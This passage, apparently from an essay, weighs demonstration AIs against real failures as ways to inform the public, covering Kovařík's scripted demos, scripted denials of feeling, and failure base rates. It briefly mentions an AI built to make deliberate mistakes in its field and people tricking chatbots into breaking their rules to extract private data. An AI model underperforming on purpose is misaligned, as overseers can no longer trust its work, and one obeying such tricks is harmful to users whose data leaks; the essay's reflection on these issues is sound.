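The same standard helps settle the argument over Kovařík's demonstration AIs. These also included one that is superhuman in some field but makes deliberate mistakes in it, and a companion that warns its user in advance and then drops its personality after an hour. The commenter who called such demonstrations propaganda wanted people to persuade others only by methods that would fail if the claim were false. A companion programmed to turn cold would upset its user whether or not real companions behave that way, so it is not evidence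 of how real ones behave.

A system that looks stranger than it is misleads people as much as one that looks kinder than it is, but it leads to different mistakes. People may refuse useful help, as some parents did in Dreyfuss and Raux's second experiment, or they may watch for absurdly literal answers and miss flattery.

This objection applies less to the ring modulator, because the information it gives listeners is true. But people have mostly heard robotic voices from clumsy telephone menus, so the effect could still mislead them about ability, and they might underestimate an AI that can win an argument. Scripted denials of feeling have a related weakness. If a company trains a chatbot to say that it feels nothing, the statement is evidence of the training but little evidence of whether the chatbot has feelings. The same was true of Sydney's declarations of love.

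Kovařík conceded that it is more honest to concentrate on failures that occur naturally. He meant cases where people trick a chatbot into breaking its own rules, which might one day let a thief get private information from someone's AI assistant. He worried somewhat that publicising such weaknesses also informs attackers, but he argued that governments, and perhaps AI systems with bad aims, would find them anyway, so it was better for everyone to know about them and fix them.

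Real failures are harder to use than invented ones because they go out of date. The same commenter suggested showing people that models could not count letters, which was a fair demonstration in 2023 but would be misleading now. Kovařík expected obvious mistakes to become so rare that users would forget about them and rely on the system too much. The remaining failures may take an expert to notice, or may appear only after an agent has worked unsupervised for days. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their agents are the best recent examples of exposing failures honestly, since they describe what the models actually did and led both companies to change their practices.

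Even a true example can mislead people if they aren't told how common it is. A company that handles a billion conversations could collect many disturbing ones even if its product is safer than most alternatives, while a rival with fewer users and a worse system might have no memorable ones. People need to know how often a system fails, and at which tasks, to decide when to check its work. Users learn from the notices required by Article 50(1) and by California's 2025 law that they are talking to a machine, but not how often the machine is wrong.
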